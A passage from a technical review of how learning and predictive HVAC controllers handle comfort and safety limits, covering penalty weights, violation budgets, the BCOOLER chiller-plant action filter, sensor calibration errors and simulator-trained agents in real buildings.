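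At the lowest comfort weights, the optimal policy was not to heat at all, which left 2,390 K h of violations, an average of 7 K day and night. Energy and comfort changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, where avoiding 1 K h of violations took only 0.0004 to 0.003 kWh/m², or about 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the house.

Avoiding the last few kelvin-hours of violation took much more energy. Going from soft MPC at weight 2 to hard MPC raised energy use from 2.16 to 2.30 kWh/m² and reduced violations from 6.47 to 4.34 K h. That is 0.066 kWh/m² for each kelvin-hour avoided (0.069 before rounding), or about 13 kWh for the house. It is more than 20 times the highest figure in the range where avoiding violations took little energy. The corresponding step took about 25 kWh per kelvin-hour with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG.

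Whether this is too much depends on the household. With MPC, going all the way from soft to hard used 27 kWh more over two weeks, which would cost less than $4 at 14.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. With SAC, it used about 134 kWh more, or $19.

### Why the hard controllers still broke the limits

Zero violations were impossible because an episode could start with the house outside its comfort band, and the controller had no cooling to correct a house that was too warm. The MPC's model was also imperfect, with a typical error of 0.25 K on data not used to fit it. Its forecasts of weather and indoor heat were exact, so it would presumably have done worse with real forecasts.

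The Lagrangian learners also did not guarantee comfort in any individual hour, because their constraint applied to expected discounted violations over the training episodes.

Unavoidable violations also drove the multiplier to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. With an allowance of zero, the estimated excess was always positive, so every update raised the multiplier. The two hard learners had in effect become weighted learners with a weight of 100, and a higher cap would have produced a different "hard" controller.

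In their main comparison, Liebeskind and colleagues report that the hard formulation used 7% more energy than the soft one at weight 2 in MPC, and about 30% more in RL. They conclude that the formulation and the weight matter more for energy use than the algorithm, since the three algorithms differed by at most 2% at weight 2. The conclusion about the weight is well supported, but the 30% figure mostly reflects the difference between a weight of 2 and a weight of 100. The researchers acknowledge that this figure depends on the cap.

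The algorithms also differed more in comfort than in energy. At weight 2, the learners had twice as many violations as MPC. Soft MPC at that weight also used less energy than both hard learners and had fewer violations. MPC had the advantage of fuller forecasts and estimates of the wall and floor temperatures, which the learners could not observe. Still, someone who chose a controller for this house because its constraint was formally hard could easily have ended up with the worse one.

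### A small allowance instead of zero

In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) tried a different way of enforcing an allowance, also in simulation. Demand response means shifting electricity use in response to prices or the needs of the grid. They simulated an office of about 100 m² where electricity cost 22.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from noon to 6 pm and 7.7 cents at other times. A good controller would cool the office in the morning and let it warm up during the expensive hours.

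Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits discomfort without penalizing it in the reward. At each update, it looks for the policy change that most improves the reward while keeping predicted violations below the allowance. If it finds no such change, it makes an update that only reduces violations.

The comparison below covers a month of cooling. Savings are relative to a controller that minimized energy use within the comfort limits. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RL algorithm, was trained with a penalty in the reward.

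| Controller | Cost saving | Violations (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a perfect model | 22.5% | 0 |
| PPO, penalty factor 0.1 | 25.9% | 30 |
| PPO, penalty factor 1 | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| PPO, penalty factor 10 | 8.4% | 0.1 |
| CPO, neural networks | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| CPO, linear policy | 16.1% | 0.3 |

With the lowest of these penalties, PPO saved more than the perfect MPC because it broke the limits. Raising the penalty tenfold removed most of the violations and about two thirds of the saving. Sanchez and Cai also tried ten penalties between 0.1 and 1, and none resulted in as few violations as CPO.

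They attribute the better result to the constraint, but that is only part of the explanation. With neural networks, CPO was only moderately better than PPO at a penalty factor of 1. Much of the remaining gain came from replacing the networks with a linear policy, and the comparison includes no penalty-based learner with a linear policy. (The linear CPO controller also used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimizing one, so its saving was in money only.)

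When Sanchez and Cai set the allowance to zero, training became unstable because the agent kept adjusting its policy to reduce violations without improving its costs. An allowance slightly above zero avoided this. This instability and the runaway multiplier in the Brussels house are practical reasons against requiring zero violations from a learning agent.

### Budgets in two occupied buildings

The people responsible for a building can also set the allowance in advance, as a budget. Two field trials by researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, tested such budgets with predictive control.

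Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, set a budget for the share of time outside the comfort limits. Their controller predicts temperatures directly from recent measurements. It then plans to stay inside the limits by a margin based on its past prediction errors. A running balance b determines the size of that margin:

b(t) = b(t−1) + η·(α − v(t))

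The budget α is the permitted share of time outside the temperature limits, and v(t) is 1 if the temperature is outside them and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 5% and η = 0.1, each 15-minute step inside the limits adds 0.005 to the balance, and each step outside subtracts 0.095, so it takes nineteen steps inside to offset one outside. The controller uses no margin when the balance is 1 or more, and the margin grows as the balance falls. The building's usual thermostat control takes over if the balance reaches zero or the temperature leaves a wider range of 15 to 30 °C.

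The researchers tested this in an occupied 600 m², 200-seat campus hall, in eight runs totaling 76 days in 2024. In the longest run, 19 days in May and June, the share of time in violation converged to the budget of 2.5%. Three one-week summer runs had budgets of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. To estimate savings, the researchers selected days with similar weather from the 5% and 10% runs and compared them with four days under the default controller. The hall used 20.5% less energy with the 5% budget and 24.3% less with the 10% budget.

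Those savings should be interpreted cautiously. The comparison periods lasted four to six days, too short to pass the duration filter of Khabbazi and colleagues. The researchers matched the days by weather, but the number of people in the hall may have differed. The default controller also cooled to a setpoint of 23 °C, two degrees below the limit, and recorded no violations. Much of the saving probably came from letting the hall get warmer within the limit. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% reduced energy use by only another 5%.

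A time budget limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. In simulations of three other buildings, the same 5% budget led to 0.03, 0.88 and 0.65 K h of violations over two weeks. Shi and Jones's later controller has a budget in kelvin-hours instead. It keeps a similar balance, but unused budget loosens the temperature limits themselves. With the settings they used, each unused kelvin-hour loosens the limit by 1 K, less a margin for prediction errors. In the field, the controller could loosen it to at most 0.5 K beyond the original limit. If violations exceed the budget, the controller restores the full margin.

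Shi and Jones ran this controller three times in the Swiss house, for six days each. They expressed the budgets as 0.015, 0.030 and 0.050 K h per 15-minute step, which are shown as totals in the table.

| Field run | Budget | Realized violation | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 6 days in July and August | 5% of time | 5.0% | 20.5% |
| Hall, 5 days in August | 10% of time | 8.3% | 24.3% |
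| House, 6 days in March | 8.6 K h | 8.4 K h | No fair comparison |
| House, 6 days in May | 17.3 K h | 16.0 K h | No fair comparison |
| House, 6 days in April | 28.8 K h | 16.4 K h | No fair comparison |

There is no savings figure for the house because the runs took place in different weather. In the April run, the heating was almost off for the last three days, yet the house stayed warm enough that much of the budget was unused. The heat pump's default controller, which ran for six days in February, had only about 1.2 K h of violations.

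Shi and Jones also tried the ordinary weighted MPC in the house, for two days at each of three weights. As the weight fell from 50 to 5 to 1, violations rose from 0.5 to 1.5 to 5.2 K h a day. Nobody could have predicted these figures from the weights alone. Violations were much easier to predict from the budgets, but two close matches in one house are weak evidence.

The simulations are more convincing on this point. In the Brussels house, which Liebeskind and colleagues also used but with different comfort limits, discomfort averaged 26.6 K h over 20 runs against a two-week budget of 26.9 K h. It stayed close to the budget with three other kinds of prediction model. With the noisiest sensors and worst forecasts, discomfort averaged 14% below a looser budget. In a simulated two-room apartment, each room stayed near its own budget, so separate budgets can prevent the discomfort from being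 concentrated in one room.

These simulations are also consistent with Liebeskind and colleagues' findings on how much energy comfort takes. Loosening the budget from 26.9 to 67.2 K h saved 0.08 kWh/m², or 0.002 kWh/m² per kelvin-hour, which is within their range for comfort that takes little energy.

### What an average permits at one moment

A budget of 17.3 K h over six days allows an average violation of 0.12 K. The house could be 0.12 K too cold the whole time, which nobody would notice, or 4 K too cold for more than four hours. A budget of 5% of the time allows 8.4 hours of violations a week, which could all fall in one afternoon and evening.

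The formal guarantee for the time budget also applies only in the long run, and it relies on the backup thermostat keeping violations within the budget whenever it runs for long enough. The average can still exceed the budget early on, by an amount that depends on the starting balance. If the hall starts with a balance of 1 and the balance never falls below zero, the average could be 10 percentage points over budget after one day and 1.5 points over after a week. In one run that Shi and colleagues started at 1, the average stayed above its 5% budget for much of the week before it converged.

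The published update rule has no upper limit on the balance, so unused budget can build up during mild weather. After 30 days without a violation, a 5% budget would have produced a balance of 14.4, and the hall could then be outside its limits for about 35 hours before the controller began to restore its margin. Because the objective still penalizes violations, the controller would not aim for them, but it would have no margin when a heat wave began. This follows from the formula and did not happen in the trial. An engineer could prevent it by capping the balance or resetting it every week.

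The 0.5 K limit in the Swiss house deals with depth more directly, by restricting how far the controller may plan to let the temperature drift. It can't prevent a deeper excursion when someone opens a window or the forecast is wrong.

### Prices against explicit limits

The best argument for a price is that the energy needed to improve comfort varies so much. In the Brussels house, avoiding one kelvin-hour of violation could take 0.1 kWh or 13 kWh, depending on how many violations remained. With a sensible price, a controller would use the 0.1 kWh but not the 13 kWh, whereas a strict limit would require it to use as much energy as necessary. A price also gives the controller a well-defined problem on days when no plan can satisfy the limits.

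It is hard to know what price to put on discomfort. Sanchez and Cai point out that people differ in how they perceive and tolerate discomfort, and that electricity tariffs complicate the choice further. A resident can say that 20 °C is too cold, but probably can't say how many cents an hour they would want in return for accepting 19 °C. The right weight on discomfort also varies between algorithms. In Liebeskind and colleagues' simulation, MPC needed a higher weight than the learning algorithms before it started to heat.

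Budgets avoid much of this. The campus trial took its 5% budget from EN 15251, a European standard for indoor environments, and anyone with the temperature log can check whether a controller stayed within it. For ordinary comfort in homes and offices, a kelvin-hour budget for each room with a cap on the depth of violations looks better than a hand-tuned weight, although the field evidence comes from one house. Both EPFL controllers still contain a penalty weight for violations beyond the adjusted limits, but the budget makes its exact value less important.

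Neither approach suits a limit whose violation does serious damage. If cooling water for a hospital scanner must stay below a certain temperature, 8.4 hours a week above it is unacceptable no matter how much energy is saved. A brief but large excursion is also unacceptable, and it would not show up in an average. For such cases, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe removing the requirement from the reward and enforcing it outside the agent.

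## Filtering actions by predicted violations in two chiller plants

A chiller plant can have dozens of limits, and penalizing violations requires a weight for each one. Luo and colleagues found these weights very hard to get for their two plants, and no formal constraint could guarantee a future sensor reading. Their RL agent, BCOOLER, instead predicted what each possible command would do to every sensor with a limit, discarded the commands that seemed likely to cause a violation, and chose among the rest mainly by energy use.

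The 2022 paper is still useful, although newer algorithms exist, because it describes in unusual detail how engineers wrote the limits, got some of them wrong and revised them.

### Two sites on alternating days

The first site was a university campus, where one plant cooled several buildings. The second was a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both used Trane's sequence of operations as the baseline controller. Engineers had tuned its rules while preparing the plants for the trials, so BCOOLER was probably compared with a better controller than the average plant has.

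Each test lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. BCOOLER and the baseline alternated days, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, about 8% of the data, so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's result. They sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by its number of hours. For example, if BCOOLER used 15% less energy in 60 mild hours and 5% less in 40 hot ones, the result would be 11%.

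The savings were about 9% at the campus and 13% at the commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. They were well designed for field experiments. They had a measured baseline, ran for months and covered whole plants, unlike many of the trials in Khabbazi and colleagues' review.

Because the researchers compared hours with the same cooling load, a controller that simply cooled less would be compared with baseline hours that also had a low load. Most of the measured saving should therefore come from producing the same cooling with less electricity. One way to do that is to supply warmer chilled water, which brings the plant closer to its temperature limits.

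BCOOLER saved more energy in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that an optimizer has fewer choices when machines run near full capacity. A plant is also most likely to break a limit at those times, and a test between seasons includes relatively few of them. The paper plots savings over time for one experiment, in which they grew as the weeks passed. More data, software fixes and autumn weather could each explain this growth, and the researchers could not separate their effects.

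### From 100,000 candidates to one command

Every five minutes, BCOOLER had about a minute to choose a command. It first generated a list of candidates. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations, so the program built each one setting by setting and dropped it as soon as it broke an action constraint. About 100,000 candidates remained, most of them close to the previous command and a few further from it.

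Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate. Each took the 50 readings and the 12 proposed settings and made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest value that each sensor with a limit would reach in that time, or the lowest if the limit was a minimum. Google (2016) had already used groups of networks to check predicted temperature and pressure against limits in a data center. The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. Their average, μ, served as the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. The networks tend to disagree more about commands that are rare in the data.

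For an upper limit u, the filter kept a candidate only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

The researchers set α to 1, so the filter adds the full uncertainty to the predicted temperature. For example, the chilled water might have an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the networks might predict a highest temperature of 44.2 °F for a candidate. The filter keeps the candidate if the uncertainty is 0.5 °F, because the sum is 44.7 °F, but rejects it if the uncertainty is 1.0 °F, because the sum is 45.2 °F.

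BCOOLER usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted power plus uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored instead, drawing a candidate at random with a preference for low predicted power *minus* uncertainty, which favored commands that might turn out better than the known ones. The numbers below are invented, except for the temperatures, which come from the example above.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
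|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted highest temperature | 44.2 °F | 44.2 °F | 43.5 °F |
| Temperature uncertainty | 0.5 °F | 1.0 °F | 0.5 °F |
| Sum, compared with 45 °F | 44.7 °F | 45.2 °F | 44.0 °F |
| Result of the filter | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
| Predicted power | 400 kW | 380 kW | 405 kW |
| Power uncertainty | 10 kW | 10 kW | 30 kW |
| Score in normal operation (lower is better) | 410 kW | – | 435 kW |
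| Score when exploring (lower is better) | 390 kW | – | 375 kW |

BCOOLER would normally choose A. When exploring, it would be more likely to choose C, which would give it more data on commands like C. B would use the least power of the three, but the filter has already removed it. With 288 decisions a day, a 5% exploration rate means about 14 exploratory commands a day, all of which have passed the filter.

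With a margin of one standard deviation, a candidate exactly at the threshold would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit if prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under the same assumption, candidate A would have about a 5% chance and candidate B about 21%. But σ only measures how much the ten networks' predictions differ. All ten networks learned from the same records, so their predictions can be close together and still be wrong. The paper does not report how often actual readings exceeded μ + σ, which one would need to know to judge the margin.

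The search probably increases the risk of violations. Warmer water takes less power to produce, so the permitted candidate that uses the least power will often be close to the temperature limit. If the networks overestimate a candidate's temperature, the filter rejects it, but if they underestimate the temperature, the candidate stays in and looks attractive. The chosen command is therefore more likely than a typical candidate to produce warmer water than predicted. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Luo and colleagues did not measure the effect.

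### Exact limits and predicted limits

The guarantee on the 59 action constraints covered only BCOOLER's recommendations. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. Several times during the trials, engineers also changed the software that turned recommendations into equipment commands.

BCOOLER was guaranteed to satisfy the 24 observation constraints only if its predictions were correct. The researchers planned to make manual adjustments where the predictions were inaccurate.

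Wrong predictions can cause excessive caution as well as violations. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) demonstrates both in a simulation unrelated to buildings, in which a planner had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk. When the planner's estimates of its distance from the limits were wrong, it predicted violations where there were none and never reached the goal. With exact distances but the wrong speed in its motion model, it planned a path that it predicted to be safe but broke the limits in three of five runs. BCOOLER's networks predicted the readings subject to limits directly from the command, so a single error could cause either excessive caution or a violation. In a plant, excessive caution would waste energy or leave the agent with no permitted command.

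The predictions also covered only 15 minutes, which is too short to account for the rule against switching a chiller more than once every two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and BCOOLER chose the other settings to suit. In those data, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less than one at 800 tons. The researchers also left the chillers' starting order, whose effects are slower still, to the existing controls.

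In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up study at DeepMind, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) simulated a plant with two chillers for 12 hours at a time. The reward favored low power, a temperature within limits and equal use of both chillers. A single agent controlling the whole plant learned to switch chillers every five minutes, which quickly raised the equal-use part of the reward but would damage real machines. When the researchers penalized frequent switching, the agents had trouble learning anything useful.

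Splitting the job between two agents worked better. One decided which chillers to run and for how long, up to four hours, and the other set the water temperatures between those decisions. The pair used 10% less energy than the single agent and switched chillers every few hours, although the single agent earned a slightly higher reward in training. Wong and colleagues did not test either version in a real plant. Their result still supports the decision not to let BCOOLER choose the number of chillers, because engineers could not have detected the problem from the reward alone.

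### Networks that ignored the command

BCOOLER's predictions were at first much worse than they appeared. The historical data covered less than a year and came entirely from the baseline's fixed rules, so many settings never changed and others changed only with the weather or the load. Suppose the rules always run one chiller at 200 tons and two at 800 tons. A network can then predict the plant's power from the load alone and do well on any test that uses the same records. But the agent has to compare different numbers of chillers at the same load, and the records contain no example of two chillers at 200 tons.

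Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the proposed command completely and predicted from the sensor readings alone. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this. In a filter the consequences could be severe. If a predicted temperature doesn't depend on the command, every candidate gets the same prediction, and the filter keeps all of them or none. (This follows from the algorithm. The paper describes the fault in the networks but no particular violation that it caused.)

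To detect the fault, the researchers borrowed an idea from software testing. They took one moment from the records, changed a single setting and checked whether the prediction moved as it should. In one test, they raised or lowered a chiller setpoint of 42 °F by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected based on the data and HVAC experts. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

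Three changes helped the networks respond to commands. The researchers cut the inputs from 176 available readings to 50, which made it harder for the networks to predict well without using the command. They also divided the network into parts, so that a prediction of water flow, for example, could use different inputs from a prediction of energy. Some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the researchers accepted to get a model that responded to commands. The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The researchers then stopped training on the baseline's records and used only those from BCOOLER's operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the baseline.

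The same problem appears in later studies. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) simulated one building for a year under an ordinary heating controller, and again with heating power that they ramped up and down. They trained the same type of network on each set of data and tested whether it predicted the correct direction of the temperature change after different heating commands. The network trained on ordinary operation was right 76% of the time, and the one trained on ramped heating was right 96% of the time. A third model, trained on many ordinarily controlled buildings, was right only 54% of the time. The test used one building at one moment on a winter night, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large.

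*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, from a hotel. The team built a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. Cooling energy rose in the records when the valves opened, but in the simulator it moved in the opposite direction to valve position on 26 of 45 units. On some units the simulator had also learned that hot rooms go with open valves, a correlation that holds in the records but doesn't show how opening a valve affects the room. The team first added corrections and then replaced the simulator. Their agents had run only in shadow mode, so these errors affected no guests.

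A filter needs data from deliberately varied commands, but collecting such data is risky before the filter works. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that varying commands this way is often infeasible in occupied buildings because it can cause comfort violations and extra cost. BCOOLER's limited exploration was a reasonable but slow compromise. Because the agent was in control only on alternate days, four weeks yielded only about 4,000 of its own records, and the campus or building manager expected it to match the baseline within a few weeks. The predictions were presumably least reliable at the start, when nobody had much experience of how the agent behaved.

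### Writing limits and relaxing them

Facility managers can recognize a problem when they look at a plant, but it is much harder to list in advance everything that could go wrong as a set of inequalities. The managers at these sites had never had to do this. They drew up the list with Trane and the researchers specifically for BCOOLER.

Some entries were simple ranges. Others were not, such as this limit on a temperature t₁:

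t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂)·(o₁ − l₂))))

The other symbols stand for sensor readings and values chosen by the manager. The paper doesn't specify which is which, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a rule could work. Suppose t₁ is the water temperature and o₁ is the outdoor temperature. The target water temperature is 48 °F at 60 °F outdoors (l₁ and l₂) and falls linearly to 42 °F at 80 °F outdoors (h₁ and h₂). The water may be up to 3 °F warmer than the target but never warmer than 50 °F (h₃). At 70 °F outdoors, the target is therefore 45 °F and the limit is 48 °F.

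A limit of this kind changes with the reading of a second sensor, so an error in that sensor can hide a violation. If the outdoor sensor read 65 °F when the temperature was really 70 °F, the limit would be 49.5 °F instead of 48 °F, and water at 49 °F would not count as a violation. Mismatched units can also cause errors. While cleaning the data, the researchers found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits. If a limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 50 °F is recorded as 10 and does not count as a violation.

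Sometimes the limits contradicted each other. The researchers noticed this when no candidate action survived the filter and BCOOLER produced no command. The paper gives no specific case, but suppose one rule requires two condenser-water pumps whenever two chillers run, a second requires at least 1,400 gallons per minute from each pump, and a third limits the total flow to 2,500 gallons per minute. Each rule sounds sensible, but running two chillers would require at least 2,800 gallons per minute, which is over the limit. If the rules for the number of chillers call for two, BCOOLER cannot recommend anything. Luo and colleagues had to trace such conflicts and work out with Trane which rules were necessary.

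They found other mistakes by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the baseline's. Several times the baseline had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. In these cases the researchers and Trane relaxed the limits.

That was probably right in most cases. If the existing controller has operated beyond a new limit for years without trouble, the limit is more likely to be wrong than the practice. But past practice doesn't prove that relaxing the limit is safe, because the baseline may have crossed it only briefly or in mild weather, whereas an optimizer will operate beyond it whenever that saves energy. Relaxing a limit also increases the saving and reduces recorded violations, so everyone involved has a reason to agree to it. Experts from outside the RL team took part in these decisions, which gives some protection. A list of the changed limits, with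 old and new values, would have let readers judge the decisions.

The filter can also run out of candidates for a reason that has nothing to do with badly written limits. Each prediction is of the highest reading from the present moment until 15 minutes later. If the water is already at 46 °F and the limit is 45 °F, that highest reading will be at least 46 °F whatever the agent does. A perfect prediction model would then reject every candidate, including the ones that cool the water fastest, and the agent would have to give up control. A soft constraint with a penalty would still have produced a command. (This too is an inference from the published algorithm, and the working system may have had an exception that the paper leaves out.)

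### A 47 °F setpoint under a 45 °F limit

Temperature sensors drift out of calibration. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared the sensor at a chiller's outlet with the one in the shared supply pipe during periods when only that chiller was running. All the water in the pipe then came from that chiller, so the two readings should have agreed closely. Often they did not, and in one plot the difference jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

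BCOOLER chose a setpoint of 47 °F (8.3 °C) despite a 45 °F limit because the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, where the limit applied. Nobody had programmed this correction; the networks learned it because they predicted the pipe temperature from the setpoint and other inputs.

This saving was harmless if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. Luo and colleagues assume that it was, but they don't mention a third, independent measurement. BCOOLER would have behaved in exactly the same way if the faulty sensor was instead the one that defined the limit. *Introduction to HVAC Operational Faults Modeling*, part of the documentation for the widely used building simulator EnergyPlus, gives the actual water temperature as the sensor's reading minus its error. The table applies this formula to three possibilities. The first matches the published account, and the other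 two are inferences.

| Faulty sensor | Chiller reading | Pipe reading | Actual water | Violation in the log | Actual violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller reads 2 °F too high | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F | None | None |
| Pipe reads 2 °F too low | 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F | None | 2 °F |
| Chiller 1 °F too high, pipe 1 °F too low | 47 °F | 45 °F | 46 °F | None | 1 °F |

The log is identical in all three rows. The uncertainty margin would not help either, because all ten networks learn from the same faulty readings, so the fault would not make their predictions differ. A baseline with a fixed setpoint of 45 °F would have kept the water at or below 45 °F in the first two cases, since it would not have corrected for the difference. In the second case, an optimizer that adapts to its sensors therefore causes a violation that the baseline would have avoided.

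An error of 2 °F is large but not extraordinary. A Canadian government maintenance checklist, CanadaBuys' *Calibration and Maintenance Checks for Recommissioning* (2019), calls for a yearly check of each chiller's supply-water sensor and accepts an error of up to 1 °F in either direction. If the pipe sensor had the same tolerance, it could differ from a chiller's sensor by 2 °F and both would pass.

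Comparing the sensors automatically would at least reveal the disagreement. CopperTree Analytics' *Chilled Water System* describes a rule from ASHRAE Guideline 36, an industry guideline on control sequences, that raises an alert when the chiller and common supply temperatures are too far apart. The alert's diagnosis is a sensor out of calibration, but finding out which one requires a separate reference thermometer.

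The effect of such errors depends on the sensor and on how the plant is running. Yang, Lin and Zhang, in *Fault impact analysis and prioritization for chilled water plants*, simulated 27 fault scenarios in a plant that could cool its water with chillers, cold outdoor air or both. When outdoor air alone cooled the water, an error of +2 °C in the chilled-water sensor had almost no effect on energy use. When the chillers also ran, the same error raised it substantially. Supply-air sensors further downstream that read too low severely affected safety in both modes.

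Repairing a sensor can cause a violation too. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F the next morning, and this time the pipe sensor would record it. BCOOLER's networks retrained every day, but they used all the data collected so far, so most of their examples would still contain the old error. The paper reports recalibration as a difficulty for learning and does not say whether it led to such a violation. A sensible precaution would be to switch the agent off after any sensor work until the model passes its tests again.

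### Switching the agent on and off

The baseline ran the plant by default. BCOOLER sent recommendations, but the building management system acted on them only after its operator turned on a switch.

Control returned to the baseline automatically if a violation exceeded a set tolerance, or if BCOOLER failed to produce a command because of a software bug or conflicting limits. Either the researchers or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch back on before the agent could resume. The paper is unclear about whether automatic shutdowns also required this.

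The filter uses predictions to block actions before they break a limit. The violation check needs no predictions, so it can catch violations the filter misses, but only after they occur. Both rely on the same sensors, so neither would have caught a faulty sensor in the supply pipe. Returning to the baseline helps only if the baseline can do better, which was impossible when a limit was too tight for any controller to meet.

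Shutdowns also served as a warning that something was wrong with the data. Automatic checks caught many missing or implausible readings, but the researchers found some problems only by watching BCOOLER closely or investigating why it had lost control.

Luo and colleagues do not report how many shutdowns occurred, how long they lasted or who started them. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether shutdowns in difficult hours made BCOOLER's violation record look better.

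### How often BCOOLER broke its limits

The paper's introduction states that BCOOLER saved energy "while satisfying system constraints", but a figure caption reports only that it satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the baseline did. The caption adds that some limits had been too tight, and both controllers violated them until the researchers and Trane made corrections.

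The figure covers one of the two experiments and averages over that experiment's whole length. The paper's text doesn't report the worst excursion, the Kelvin-hours of violation or how long the violations lasted either.

BCOOLER used 9 to 13% less energy and, at the site in the figure, apparently broke the limits about as often as the baseline, a controller that everyone already accepted. This is fairly reassuring for a building owner but less impressive as evidence for the filter. The engineers wrote these limits for BCOOLER, and the baseline's rules were never designed around them, so one might expect an agent that checks 100,000 candidate actions against every limit to break them clearly less often than rules that don't check at all. Limits that no controller could satisfy would explain part of the similarity. Operating closer to the limits to save energy, together with ordinary prediction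 errors, could explain the rest.

The limits were also revised during the experiment, which complicates the comparison. If an upper limit rises from 44 to 45 °F halfway through, water at 44.5 °F is a violation only in the first half. Applying the final limits to the whole experiment would then give a lower count than applying the limits in force at the time, and the paper doesn't say which method the figure uses. It is also unclear whether the figure excludes the two hours after each handover, as the energy analysis does.

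The evidence for comfort is also indirect. Luo and colleagues infer that occupants were as comfortable as before from the fact that the plant stayed within the limits set by the building managers. They give no data on complaints, survey responses or room temperatures. Rooms are usually comfortable when the water is at the right temperature, but a blocked valve or an undersized coil can leave one room hot while every reading in the plant is normal.

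Luo and colleagues did not test any component of BCOOLER on its own. The filter, the uncertainty margin, the rules for the number of chillers, the corrected limits and the people watching the system operated together, and any of them may have prevented violations. To measure the margin's effect, for example, the researchers could have alternated days with α at 0 and at 1 while keeping the limits fixed. They judged such comparisons infeasible because weather, load, sensors and equipment changed too much during a three-month trial for each version to run under enough different conditions.

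## Learning controllers in homes and offices

Plant engineers watched BCOOLER closely while it ran. A house or small office usually has no such staff, and the occupants feel the effects of a bad decision directly. How a learning controller performs in its first days is therefore very important, and this depends on how its designers prepared it. They can train it in a simulator, have it imitate an existing controller, or let it learn in the building itself. Some trials combine two of these methods.

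### Three ways to prepare an agent

An agent can make thousands of mistakes in a simulator without affecting any occupants, but the policy it learns is suited to the simulated building. Suppose an office is at 19 °C during the night and must reach 21 °C by 7 am. In the simulator, full heating warms the office by 1 K an hour, so the agent learns to start at 5 am. If the real office warms by only 0.7 K an hour, it will be at 20.4 °C when people arrive. The agent will keep heating, but the office will already be 0.6 K below its limit, and this will happen again every cold morning unless the policy changes.

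Imitation learning needs no simulator. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, trains a network to reproduce the commands in an existing controller's records. The network also copies that controller's faults, and it has few examples of situations the controller avoided. If an office never fell below 20 °C in the records, they don't show what to do at 17 °C after someone has left a window open overnight.

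An agent that learns on site has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. For example, it may turn the heating off on a winter evening and learn from the result that this makes the house cold. In a building with a lot of concrete, the effect takes hours to appear, so the agent could repeat the mistake several times before the temperature changes.

Accounts differ on whether any reinforcement learning (RL) agent has controlled a real building without pretraining. One view in the review literature is that the agent in every RL field trial was pretrained. Mulayim and colleagues, however, list a 2016 test in Leuven, Belgium, in which an agent learned entirely on site to run an air conditioner when solar panels were producing power. It learned by interacting with a test room for 15 days, and the test itself lasted three days. Both accounts can be right if the 15 days count as pretraining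 in the real room. The trial took place in a living laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how well a family would tolerate 15 days of learning. The other three earlier residential trials on the list, which lasted 5, 5 and 30 days, all used simulators.

### A summer in a Swiss office

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested a simulator-trained controller in a 23 m² office in Dübendorf, Switzerland, normally used by one or two people. Water pipes in the concrete ceiling cool or heat the room, which is called a thermally activated building system. The agent set the valve that feeds these pipes every five minutes. It was trained with SAC, one of the algorithms in the Brussels simulation, and had to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C from 7 am to 9 pm, Monday to Saturday, while using little energy.

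The simulator had one store of heat for the room and another for the ceiling, and the researchers fitted it to two weeks of data. On a later week, its typical error was 0.59 °C, more than a quarter of the width of the comfort band. It also missed late-afternoon peaks, probably because nobody had measured the heat from appliances and lights. The agent trained on 30 repetitions of summer 2022 in this simulator, so it could not learn to cool the room before those peaks.

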